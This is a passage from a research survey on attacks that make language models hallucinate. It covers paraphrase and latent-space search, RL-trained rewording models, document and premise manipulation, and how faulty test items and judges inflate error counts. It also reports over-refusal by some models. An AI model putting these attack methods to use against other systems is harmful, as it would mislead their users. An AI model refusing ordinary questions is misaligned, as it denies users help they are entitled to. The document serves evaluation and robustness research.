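SECA can try only the rewordings that its proposer writes. *REALISTA*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a search in latent space, where lists of numbers inside a model represent prompts. These numbers can change by any amount, so the search can move gradually toward a wrong answer instead of jumping from one finished sentence to another. But the search must turn the numbers back into text, and earlier latent-space attacks often produced text that was not a valid rewording.

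REALISTA avoids this by limiting the directions in which the search can move. For each question, it builds a dictionary of edits, each corresponding to a coherent rewording with the same meaning. It then searches over combinations of these edits. With two edits, for instance, it could apply mostly the first and a little of the second, then adjust the proportions to make the wrong answer more likely.

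On open-source models, *REALISTA* reports results "superior or comparable" to those of earlier realistic attacks, so the larger search space doesn't always help. The gain is clearer on large reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. REALISTA made these models hallucinate when they answered in their own words, a setting where the paper reports that earlier realistic attacks fail. SECA was designed for multiple-choice questions, where a single letter can stand for the wrong answer.

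Combining valid edits can produce an invalid one. "Doubling p gives 24" and "p is half of 24" are both correct rewordings of 24 = 2p, but combining them could produce "half of p is 24", which makes p equal to 48. The final text therefore still needs a check against the original question.

### Training a model to reword questions

SECA and REALISTA run a new search for every question. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, instead train a paraphraser once, which can then reword any question without a search. The paraphraser starts as Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and the target during training is another copy of the same model. DeepSeek-V3 judges whether each rewording keeps the meaning and whether the target's answer is right. The training set consists of about 7,000 questions that the target answered correctly in their original form, taken from SimpleQuestions, a dataset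 of short factual questions.

The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the paraphraser write several rewordings of the same question and makes those with higher rewards than the rest of the group more likely in future. Training has two stages with different rewards:

- **Stage 1:** R = 1 + D if the rewording keeps the meaning, and 0 otherwise.
- **Stage 2:** R = 1 + D + H if the rewording keeps the meaning and the target's answer is not fully right, and 0 otherwise.

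D runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for rewordings that differ more from the others in the group. H is 2 for a wrong answer and 1 for a partial match, such as an answer that is too broad. In stage 2, a valid rewording with D = 0.5 earns 3.5 if the target answers wrongly and nothing if it answers correctly. Stage 1 comes first because an untrained paraphraser often changes the meaning of the question. Most of its rewordings would therefore earn nothing in stage 2, and it would have little to learn from.

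Yu and colleagues tested the paraphraser on eight targets and three datasets, using only questions that the target had answered correctly. They turned off random sampling in the targets, so a changed answer must come from the changed wording. Their K therefore counts different rewordings, while in *SECA* it counts repeated attempts. The table shows the error rates of four targets for one rewording and for the worst of five.

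| Target | SimpleQuestions | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37%, 74% | 37%, 82% | 46%, 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35%, 71% | 37%, 81% | 55%, 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40%, 51% | 46%, 61% | 42%, 54% |
| GPT-5 | 10%, 26% | 8%, 18% | 6%, 15% |

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest target and by far the most stable. The high rates for the small models are harder to interpret, because those models answered few questions correctly in the original wording. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, answered only 23% of SimpleQuestions and 15% of PopQA correctly. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses, which almost any change of wording could turn into errors.

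Some of the counted errors are also not false answers in the usual sense. In one example, the correct answer was "Greek", and two rewordings changed the target model's answer to "English" and "film". "English" is a false answer of the right kind, but "film" suggests the model misread the question. In another example, the answer changed from "Spanish" to "unknown", which states nothing false. PopQA's scoring also relies on exact matching, so a right answer in an unexpected form may count as an error.

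A human check supports the claim that most of the rewordings keep the original question's meaning. At least three graduate students judged each of 500 rewordings, and the majority accepted 83% of them. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87% of the full dataset. These similar rates don't show how often the students and DeepSeek-V3 agreed about the same rewording.

### What the training contributes

Yu and colleagues compared their paraphraser with untrained models given the same instructions to find out what the training had added. The table shows their results on TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B as the target. The last column divides the error rate by the share of valid rewordings. It is an approximation because that share covers the whole dataset, not only the questions the target had answered correctly.

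| Paraphraser | Valid rewordings | Errors with one rewording | Errors per valid rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 65% | 30% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after stage 1 | 80% | 39% | 48% |
| Hallucination-R1 (both stages) | 87% | 46% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3, untrained | 98% | 51% | 52% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the paraphraser's success to their training strategy rather than model size. Training raised the error rate by 15 points, mostly because the paraphraser preserved the question's meaning more often. Valid rewordings became only slightly more likely to cause errors. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, caused more errors with one rewording without this training, although Hallucination-R1 was marginally ahead with five (86% to 85%). With training, a very small model can come close to a large one at this task.

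All of these paraphrasers were told to find wording that exposes the target's weaknesses, and were given double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language as suggestions. Comparing them can separate the effect of training from the effect of the instructions, but it can't show how much worse the target does on these rewordings than on ones people would normally write.

Yu and colleagues compared rewordings that caused errors with rewordings that did not, a comparison *SECA* lacks. On SimpleQuestions, with Qwen2.5-3B as the target, the two groups overlapped heavily in length and grammatical complexity. The harmful rewordings were slightly longer and more complex on average, but neither feature was enough to predict which rewording would cause an error. Length may therefore matter, but much less than *SECA*'s comparison suggests. Yu and colleagues say it remains an open question which features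 make a rewording harmful.

They also fine-tuned a target model, Qwen3-8B, on reworded SimpleQuestions items paired with the correct answers, then tested it on up to eight valid rewordings of each new question. With Hallucination-R1's rewordings, the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording rose from 6% to 17%. With DeepSeek-V3's, it rose from 6% to 18%, so the gain wasn't specific to one paraphraser's style. The share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell, from 38% to 35% with Hallucination-R1's rewordings and from 42% to 36% with DeepSeek-V3's.

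The tuned model became more consistent but did not appear to learn more facts. Yu and colleagues compared it only with the untuned version, however. Training on the original questions might have produced part of the gain, for example by teaching the model what form the answers should take. The experiment also tested only the target model, so it doesn't show that a detector would improve.

### Errors that ordinary rewording causes

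Even ordinary rewording changes many answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions from four benchmarks. Overall accuracy usually changed modestly between wordings, but many individual answers switched between right and wrong, with mismatch rates above 23% in the worst cases. The failures were larger when they looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly in the original wording.

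Accuracy can stay stable even when individual answers change, because some become wrong while others become right. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an ordinary rewording turns 100 right answers wrong and 90 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls only from 70% to 69%. A test limited to the 700 questions the model first got right would show a failure rate of 14%, because it would exclude the 90 answers that improved.

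SECA and Hallucination-R1 both start from questions that the target gets right, so they can find only changes from right to wrong. SECA's comparison with the unchanged questions accounts for errors from repeated sampling, but not for errors that any rewording would cause. To measure what the search adds, researchers would need to give the same target ordinary paraphrases of the same questions, with the same number of attempts. For GPT-5, that would show how much of the 6% to 10% error rate with a single Hallucination-R1 rewording would have occurred with any rewording.

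## Altering documents, queries and premises

In many applications, the answer should come from the prompt rather than from the model's training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages relevant to the user's question, and the language model answers from them. The prompt may also contain the user's own claims, some of them wrong. Researchers test how models handle this material by changing a document in the prompt, rewording the question but not the document, or adding a false claim to the user's message.

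### Rewriting the document

A model that answers a question about a passage correctly may have read the passage, or it may have remembered the answer. Editing the passage so that it supports a different answer helps to tell which. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *ReEval*, automate this with a program that they first called AutoDebug. One of their questions asks when Athens emerged as the wealthiest Greek city state, which the original passage puts in the late 6th century BCE. The program works in four steps:

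1. Ask ChatGPT the question with the passage, and keep the question only if the answer is right.
2. Ask ChatGPT for a wrong answer, in this case "the early 4th century BCE".
3. Have ChatGPT rewrite the passage, replacing the old answer with the new one wherever it occurs.
4. Give the target model the new passage and the same question. The correct answer is now "the early 4th century BCE".

A target that still answers "the late 6th century BCE" has probably relied on memory, and its answer is true but not supported by the passage. If it gives some other date, it has probably misread the passage. The accuracy score counts both as errors, so it can't show how many errors came from relying on memory.

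ReEval can also keep the answer unchanged and surround it with extra material. It extracts the sentence that supports the answer, retrieves related Wikipedia passages, and merges them into one denser text. For this version, Yu, Cheng and colleagues used only questions that ChatGPT got wrong without the passage, so that it couldn't answer from memory. They made two of these texts per question, and a target model had to answer correctly from both.

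The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. It covers only questions that each model had answered correctly from the original passage.

| Target | Answer swapped | Context enriched |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 72% | 56% |
| ChatGPT | 77% | 62% |
| PaLM | 80% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 74% |

These models date from 2023, and some of the errors came from faulty test passages. Human annotators judged 500 of the swapped passages and found that 9% didn't support the new answer. GPT-4 failed on 15% of swapped passages, so faulty passages could account for more than half of its failures.

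ReEval uses ChatGPT's answers to choose its starting questions. It then keeps every rewritten passage, whether or not it causes an error, rather than searching for the most damaging edit. Its failure rates are therefore averages over edited passages, while SECA's come from the most damaging rewordings found.

Newer models follow edited documents more closely, at least when the prompt makes clear that they should. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 followed a contradicting document 98% of the time in a single-turn test and 84% in a multi-turn version. Gemini followed the document 97% of the time in the single-turn test, but only 12% when the prompt was framed around the model's own knowledge. A low score on such a test may therefore be due more to the instructions than to an inability to read the document.

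The measured effect of false input also depends on the judge. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models turn structured facts, some of them false, into text. With Kimi K3 as the judge, the false facts lowered faithfulness by only 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Kimi K3 was the paper's main judge because it agreed best with human annotators. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, the effect was three to four times larger.

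### Rewording the query while the document stays fixed

Sharma and colleagues edit only the query and assume that the search component returns the same document for every rewording. In a deployed system, rewording the query would often change which passages the search returns. Keeping the document fixed means that any loss of faithfulness comes from the language model.

As in SECA, a rewording counts only if a language model judges that it and the original query imply each other. A one-way check would be too weak, because a narrower question can imply a broader one without being equivalent to it.

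The targets were five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and five commercial models, most of them small. The questions came from three datasets. ANAH-v2 has fairly short passages on general topics, and FailSafeQA has long financial filings. The FaithEval subset has deliberately false documents, so answers that are faithful to those documents are usually false.

The attacks on the commercial models could use only the text of the answers. One was a version of SECA that replaces the probability of a chosen wrong answer with a judge's hallucination score. The table shows the share of faithful answers before and after this attack.

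| Target | ANAH-v2 | FailSafeQA | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% → 86% | 100% → 84% | 86% → 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 100% → 78% | 98% → 72% | 84% → 42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% → 76% | 94% → 72% | 72% → 22% |
| GPT-5-chat | 100% → 90% | 96% → 82% | 92% → 38% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 100% → 60% | 98% → 46% | 82% → 36% |

The abstract reports a loss of faithfulness of "up to 50% for GPT-5-mini", which refers to the model's 50-point drop on FaithEval. The attack made about 70% of its previously faithful answers unfaithful. GPT-5-chat started from a higher level and lost slightly more, 54 points.

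Sharma and colleagues' samples are small. They report 100 examples per test, but every accuracy in the table is an even percentage, which suggests there were only 50. With 50 questions, GPT-5-mini's 22% is uncertain by about 11 points either way. Like *SECA*, their paper doesn't compare its attack with ordinary rewordings of the same questions.

The drops on FaithEval are harder to interpret than the others, because an answer that departs from a false document may well be true. One FaithEval passage describes devil facial tumour disease, a cancer that Tasmanian devils pass on by biting, as a "non-infectious, cell-cycle disease". MiniMax M2.1 repeated this when asked the original question. After an attack reworded the question, it correctly answered that the disease is a transmissible cancer, but this counts as a hallucination because the passage doesn't support it. The reworded question also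 called for a "specific, modern biological classification", which could encourage the model to ignore the passage.

Small changes in format can matter as much as changes in wording. SRA, the most successful attack on the open models overall, keeps the question intact and appends up to three tokens. In one case it added the letter "A" after a question about the 2017 Pohang earthquake in South Korea. Llama 3.2 1B then continued the text as a multiple-choice question, invented the remaining options and picked a wrong one. Sharma and colleagues treat the suffix as adding no meaning, although an "A" after a question mark does look like the start of a list of options. They do acknowledge that SRA isn't strictly comparable to the other attacks.

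### Refusals counted as failures

Three of the attacks on open models (GCG, AutoDAN and one version of SECA) work by raising the probability of a fixed target text. Open-ended questions have no option letter to use as the target. Sharma and colleagues therefore used "Unable to answer" for every question, so these attacks search for prompts that make the model refuse to answer.

A model that refuses to answer when the document contains the answer fails the user and makes a false claim about the document, but it doesn't invent a fact about the subject. To see how much this distinction matters, Sharma and colleagues used a language model to label each failure. The table shows the results for two attacks, each with one version for open models and one for commercial models.

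| Attack and targets | Refusal or hedging | Faulty inference | Misreading | Unsupported content | Not doing the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECA, open | 56.4% | 17.6% | 21.3% | 5.9% | 12.2% |
| PAIR, open | 44.3% | 30.2% | 21.7% | 8.5% | 16.0% |
| SECA, commercial | 22.7% | 28.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| PAIR, commercial | 23.4% | 35.5% | 15.9% | 19.6% | 13.1% |

A failure can have several labels or none. The label percentages for SECA on commercial models add up to 81%, so at least 19% of those failures have none of the five labels. Unsupported content, the label closest to what most people mean by hallucination, always accounts for less than 20% of failures.

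The target text doesn't explain all the refusals. In PAIR, an attacking model repeatedly rewords the query in response to a judge's verdicts. PAIR uses no target text, yet 44% of its successes on open models were refusals. Small models may refuse more readily when a question is worded in an unfamiliar way.

Excluding refusals would lower SECA's success rate against GPT-5-mini on FaithEval from 70% to about 54%, if refusals made up 22.7% of those successes, the share published for commercial models. Against Llama 3.1 8B on the same dataset, the rate would fall from 61% to about 26%. These are rough estimates, because the published shares pool all targets and datasets.

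The model is more clearly at fault in some cases than in others. Gemma 3 1B correctly said that a German warehouse, the Speicher Allgemeine, was built as a granary. But when asked about the "initial intent behind the creation" of the building, it answered that the aim was to transform concrete silo technology, a clear misreading of the passage, which mentions this only as an effect.

MiniMax M2.1 correctly named the Yangsan Fault as the "initial suspected cause" of the Pohang earthquake. When the question asked for the "leading theory" instead, the model replied that it couldn't answer from the passages. That refusal is at least defensible, because the document describes a dispute in which different bodies blamed different faults, and the leading theory needn't be the initial one.

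### Fabricated details in clinical cases

In the tests above, the model should follow the document, but other tests put a falsehood in the prompt that the model should catch. *Large Language Models Are Highly Vulnerable to Adversarial Hallucination Attacks* (2025) describes 300 simulated patient cases, each with one fabricated laboratory test, clinical sign or medical condition. Physicians validated the cases, and six models responded to them under three conditions, producing 5,400 outputs. An output counted as a hallucination if it elaborated on the fabricated detail.

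Here "adversarial" refers to the misleading content. The researchers wrote the cases in advance, and no program searched for the fabrications that worked best.

The models elaborated on the fabrication in 50% to 82% of outputs, depending on the model and the condition. A warning in the prompt reduced the average from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best model overall, it reduced the rate from 53% to 23%. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a press release on the journal version, describes the warning as one line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate.

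Setting the temperature to 0 made no significant difference. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. If random sampling had caused the elaborations, this setting should have reduced them. More likely, accepting the fabrication was already the models' most probable response.

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, a follow-up with a newer model, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern. GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the fabricated detail in 65% of runs, more than GPT-4o, but the rate fell to 7.67% with a warning prompt. Such a large drop strongly suggests that GPT-5 had some ability to recognise the fabrications. By default, it seems to have accepted the case notes as given and continued with the task.

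### Questions that assume something false

A user can also put a falsehood into the question. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested this with about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, some true and some false. Each claim was turned into five queries that assume it more and more strongly. The first is a neutral question, the second expresses a tentative belief in the claim, the third expresses a firm belief, the fourth asks for an article supporting the claim, and the fifth demands one with citations.

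Reasoning models did only slightly better than the same models with reasoning off or reduced. Averaged over the five levels, they failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. At the strongest level, they failed on 37% to 70%. Part of that increase may come from following instructions, since a model can write a supporting article on request without endorsing the claim. It is harder to excuse fabricated evidence, which appeared in about 12% of the 240 failures that Sathyanathan and colleagues read closely, almost always in response to the two writing requests.

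Models also accept premises that they would reject if asked directly. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 non-existent terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" from "nuclear chemistry". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly treated an invented term as real 6% of the time when asked whether it existed, but 42% of the time when asked what it meant, a question that presumes the term exists.

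In PhantomBench, refusing to answer is the correct response, whereas Sharma and colleagues count it as a failure. Jung and Gonen point out that models can score well by refusing too much. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which had the lowest hallucination rates of the six main models, were also more likely to refuse questions about real concepts. Of 64 refusals that Jung and Gonen checked by hand, 17% still included a hallucination about something related.

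Methods for catching false premises have a similar drawback in that they also reject many true ones. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) tested fact-checking models on the assumptions behind questions about cancer. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 96% of the false assumptions but accepted only 31% of the true ones. MiniCheck, the detector that compares claims with sources, rejected 99% of the false assumptions when given four passages but accepted only about a tenth of the true ones. It is built to reject whatever its passages don't support, so missing evidence may explain some of its false alarms.

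The balance depends on how common false premises are. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 real questions put to chatbots and found false premises in about 13%. They then combined each method's scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

V = 0.13 V_F + 0.87 V_T

V_F is the score on questions with false premises and V_T the score on the rest. Suppose one method scores 2 on false premises and 5 on true ones, while one that challenges premises more often scores 5 and 4. If 13% of questions have false premises, the first method scores 4.61 overall and the second 4.13. In the actual tests, simply answering the question scored best overall, and the methods that caught the most false premises tended to do worst on normal questions. The 13% figure is a rough estimate, and Wang and colleagues expect a higher share in fields such as medicine, where users know less.

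The clinical warning could have the same drawback. To find out, researchers would need to give models the warning with cases in which every detail is real, and count how often the models' answers cast doubt on a genuine test or condition.

### When the prompt deserves trust

These tests measure different abilities, and some of them reward opposite behaviour.

| What the researcher changes | Ability measured | Accepting what the prompt says | Refusing to answer |
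|---|---|---|---|
| The document | Reading | Correct | Error |
| The wording of the query | Stability under rewording | Correct | Error |
| A detail or premise | Willingness to contradict the user | Error | Usually correct |

A model that accepted everything in its prompt as true would answer correctly on every swapped passage in ReEval and elaborate on every fabricated detail in the clinical cases. Averaging the two results into one hallucination rate would hide this difference. It would also mix two meanings of "hallucination", since the document tests measure unsupported answers and the clinical cases measure false ones.

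A model rarely has advance information about whether a document is reliable, and it can err by following a wrong document or rejecting a correct one. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) gave models documents that conflicted with their own knowledge. The most common failure was silent adoption, in which the model follows the document without registering any conflict. Gemini and two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but not in the explanation shown to the user.

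*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet was too suspicious of documents. When an official-sounding document contradicted the model's own view, the model reported the document's claim as written only 67% of the time. This fell to 10% when the model reasoned step by step, often because it treated the source as a parody or a thought experiment. It was also suspicious of documents whose claims were correct but counterintuitive.

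A model can avoid both errors by reporting what the document says and adding that it looks wrong. For the edited Athens passage, it could answer that the text gives the early 4th century BCE but that the correct date is probably the late 6th. *Cited but Unused* (2026) found such answers in a quarter of the records for Qwen2.5-14B, but only once for a model with 7 billion parameters and never for smaller ones. The original scoring rule was designed to detect one value or the other, so it discarded these answers as undecided.

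## Checking that a generated test is valid

A generated question can have a wrong reference answer, a rewording can change the question's meaning, and the judge that scores the reply can make a mistake. Any of these faults can make a correct answer from the target model look like an error. A search for failures keeps everything that looks like an error, so it collects faulty items along with real errors, and an adaptive search then looks for more of both.

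### How a few faulty items can dominate the results

Suppose a program generates 10,000 items, 5% of them are faulty, and the scoring counts every faulty item as an error. A model that errs on 2% of the 9,500 valid items makes 190 real errors. The program records 690 errors, and 500 of them (72%) are spurious. A weaker model that errs on 20% of the valid items makes 1,900 real errors, so only 500 of its 2,400 recorded errors (21%) are spurious. If f is the share of faulty items and e is the model's error rate on valid ones, then

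spurious share = f / (f + (1 − f)e)

The same fault rate therefore matters more as models improve. It also matters more to someone who reads the individual errors than to someone who reads only the overall score. The better model's measured error rate rises from 2% to 6.9%, which is misleading but still low, while almost three quarters of the listed "errors" aren't errors.

Real datasets show the same effect. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked samples from 15 older benchmarks that leading models had nearly mastered. In most of these benchmarks, more than half of the models' failures came from wrong answer keys or badly written questions. For example, one question includes the statement "You had 14 bags" of cookies and then asks how many bags there were, but the answer key gives 2. Some failures were real, though, and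 dismissing all the remaining errors as noise would have hidden them. Most of the models, including o3-mini, gave the wrong answer when asked what "it" refers to in a sentence about someone who stirs coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink".

Humanity's Last Exam is a fixed dataset of 2,500 very hard questions, but its makers designed it so that leading models would fail. The research company FutureHouse audited 321 of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers, and another 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI, which helped make the exam, later put the error rate at 18%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or unphysical reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions.

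Ríos links the high error rate to how the exam's questions were selected. Hasty review probably contributed too, since The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question. The audits can't show how much each cause contributed.

### How reliable the automatic checks are

The equivalence checker in *SECA* accepted every rewording that the two human annotators accepted (perfect recall), but one annotator rejected 23% of the rewordings it accepted and the other rejected 32% (precision of 0.774 and 0.677). All its mistakes therefore let through questions whose meaning had changed. These mistakes are more harmful than rejecting valid rewordings when a search keeps the questions that a model fails.

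Raw agreement between two raters can be high by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same number of yeses but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. SECA's published figures are consistent with a sample of 52 rewordings, of which the checker accepted 31 and the first annotator accepted 24. The two agreed on 45 of the 52, so p_o is 0.865. Random verdicts at those rates would agree 49.3% of the time, so p_e is 0.493 and kappa is (0.865 − 0.493) / (1 − 0.493) = 0.73. Kappa between the checker and the second annotator was 0.63.

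*SECA* also reports that its final prompts have an equivalence error of zero. This figure is uninformative because the same checker filtered the prompts and computed the error. If 23% of the final prompts had changed the question and all of them counted as successes, they would make up most of the 28% success rate against GPT-4o Mini. That is the worst case, and the true effect is probably smaller because an annotator may reject a rewording for losing a detail that doesn't affect the answer.

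Sharma and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on 150 examples from their attacks on queries. They also measured how well the two annotators agreed with each other, which *SECA* does not report. The table gives kappa for each pair.

| Decision | Judge and annotator 1 | Judge and annotator 2 | Annotators 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the two queries equivalent? | 0.680 | 0.639 | 0.634 |
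| Is the answer a hallucination? | 0.799 | 0.860 | 0.792 |

The judge's judgments matched each person's about as closely as people's judgments matched each other's. This is reassuring about the judge, but less reassuring about whether the questions are equivalent. People often disagree about whether two questions mean the same thing, and a stronger judge wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

An attack counts as a success only if the judge labels the queries equivalent and the answer a hallucination, so a mistake in either label can create a false success. Measured against the first annotator's labels, the judge's precision was 0.815 for equivalence and 0.750 for hallucination. If the two kinds of mistake are independent and occur at the same rates among successes, only about 61% of the recorded successes are real (0.815 × 0.750). Using the second annotator's labels, the figure is 78%.

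Comparing answers with web pages also produces errors. In *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023) extracted facts from GPT-3 and checked many of them automatically. Their program searched Google for the subject and relation, then marked the fact as true if the object appeared in the first 40 words of the results. They inspected 500 facts marked true and 500 marked false. Of those marked true, 4.1% were wrong, and of those marked false, 22% were true. For example, the program rejected the statement that the Boston Celtics play in the "National Basketball Association (NBA)", but would have accepted it without the abbreviation.

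The 4.1% matters most for Cohen and colleagues because they wanted a collection of true facts. The wrongly rejected facts only make their method look less accurate than it is. But someone searching for a model's errors would keep the facts marked false, and more than a fifth of those would actually be true. HalluHunter's measure for open answers produced spurious errors at the same rate.

### Computing the answer before writing the question

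Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian (2026), in *DRBENCHER*, calculate the reference answers to try to prevent errors in them. Their program picks an entity from Wikidata, retrieves numbers about it and runs a formula on them. A language model then writes a question that describes the entity without naming it. One question describes the Chilean city of Los Ángeles and asks for its population density. Code reruns the calculation to confirm the answer, and the program discards any question that the question-writing model can already solve, with or without tools.

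Annotators still found faults in 86 of the 354 finished questions, so only 76% were valid.

| Fault | Questions |
|---|---|
| Outdated or incorrect data | 30 |
| Description that fits more than one entity, or is otherwise ambiguous | 24 |
| Detail invented by the language model | 19 |
| Wrong entity | 9 |
| Fact about a linked entity attached to the wrong one | 4 |

A question can be faulty even when the calculation behind it is correct. Wikidata places the Nufenen Pass in the Lepontine Alps, which border the Uri Alps, but in one question the pass itself borders the Uri Alps. In biochemistry, the language model changed "found in" an organism to "produced by" it. Outdated data were mostly a problem in finance, where companies publish new figures every quarter.

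Discarding solvable questions may have raised the fault rate, since a question is hard to solve when its reference answer is wrong. Lee and colleagues checked validity only after this step, so the size of the effect is unknown. They then tested models on the 268 valid questions, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, answered 20% correctly. If the 86 faulty questions had been kept and counted as errors, they would have made up 29% of its errors. For a model that answered 90% of the valid questions correctly, the share would have been 76%.

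The 76% figure is uncertain. Annotators disagreed on 24% of the 159 questions that received two independent verdicts, which is as high as the fault rate they were trying to measure. Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa, was only 0.30, though Lee and colleagues point out that alpha is sensitive to a few borderline cases when faults are uncommon. The paper's first author reviewed every annotation and gave the final verdict, so the published rate depends heavily on one person's judgement.

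### What each remedy catches

| Remedy | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | Rewordings that change the question | A wrong answer to the original question | A model call for each candidate |
| Computed answers | Invented or miscalculated answers | Outdated data and unclear wording | Only questions that a formula can answer |
| Judge from another model family | Mistakes peculiar to one family | Mistakes that families share | Access to a second model |
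| Comparing many models | Answer keys that strong models reject | Wrong keys that strong models share | Answers from many models |
| Human review of failures | Most faults that create spurious errors | Faults that hide real errors | Expert time |

Two-way entailment removes many false successes. Sharma and colleagues ran the GCG attack with only a numerical limit on how much the new query could differ from the original. Under the strictest limit, the attack appeared to succeed against Gemma 3 1B on 80% of questions, but on only 20% after the entailment check. The percentages fit a test of 15 questions, which would mean that successes fell from 12 to 3. With looser limits, the attack appeared to succeed on nearly every question, but the check rejected almost all of those successes.

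Some doubtful rewordings still get through. One of the paper's examples changes "the total number of shares" to "the total number per share", which makes little sense, and the target's refusal to answer counts as a failure. Another reworded query asks "which companies" compete with the investment company Hercules Capital and belong to the same industry, but the filing lists kinds of competitor, such as banks and venture funds. Qwen3-4B replied that it couldn't answer from the passages, which is arguably correct.

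A judge from another model family is preferred because a model may overlook its own mistakes or favour its own answers. Sharma and colleagues tested for favouritism because their judge was also one of the models being tested. Its agreement with the two annotators (kappa) was 0.83 and 0.89 on its own answers, and 0.81 with both on GPT-5-nano's. By one annotator's count, it missed about 10% of the hallucinations in its own answers and none in GPT-5-nano's. The 10% is consistent with 2 misses out of 21, which is too few to show a bias or rule one out.

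DRBENCHER used one model, gpt-oss-120b, to write, check and filter its questions. When Lee and colleagues repeated the filtering with Llama 4 Maverick, all 89 questions that passed both filters had identical reference answers. The answers had to match because the filter discards questions without changing their answers. Lee and colleagues propose using a judge from another model family to catch invented details, rerunning the calculations on current data, and querying the database to confirm that each description fits only one entity. These measures target 73 of the 86 faults. If they caught all 73 without removing any valid questions, validity would rise to 95%, but nobody has yet tested them on these questions.

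Comparing many models can reveal a wrong answer key without anyone reading the question. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, analysed the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 benchmark items. For each item, they modelled the probability that a model agrees with the key as

P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones, and c is the level for very weak models. The ceiling d is the probability that an extremely strong model agrees with the key. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged it if d = 0 fitted better. In those cases, stronger models agreed with the key less often, which suggests that the key is wrong.

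Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled. A much simpler method, which ranked items by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key, reached 91.5%. However, GPT-5.4 classified labels as right or wrong by combining the judgements of several strong models. If those models share a mistake, the method can flag a correct label and the evaluation will count that as a success. The comparison is also least trustworthy for questions that even the best models get wrong, which are the ones a search is mainly meant to find.

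Human review is expensive, but reviewers can check only the answers marked wrong. In the example with 10,000 items, they would read the better model's 690 recorded errors and, if they judged every case correctly, remove all 500 spurious ones. Vendrow and colleagues similarly inspected every question that at least one of several leading models got wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a narrower rule for statistics exams, which sends a question to review only if at most one model answered it correctly. The rule uncovered two wrong answer keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. It also flagged questions that were difficult but valid, so a low score alone doesn't prove that a question is faulty.

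Reviewing only failures can only raise a model's score. It misses items where the answer key is wrong and the model gives the same wrong answer, because these count as successes. Vendrow and colleagues therefore describe their fault counts as lower bounds. Reviewing a random sample of successes too would show how often the model and the key share an error.

Experts can't always determine whether a question is valid. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside specialists examine all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, compared the answers with repeated attempts by several models, and left the final decision to their own experts. Two independent teams then proposed repairs for the flawed questions that seemed fixable. Of the 2,500 questions, 668 passed unchanged, 1,143 needed repair and 689 remained uncertain. Models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised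 exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

Zhai and colleagues published the uncertain questions as a separate group, with a note on the expertise each one needs. Researchers who search for failures could do the same and report a range for the number of real errors. If reviewers confirmed 50 of 100 recorded errors, rejected 25 and couldn't decide on the other 25, the range would be 50 to 75.

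## What failures on selected prompts say about ordinary use

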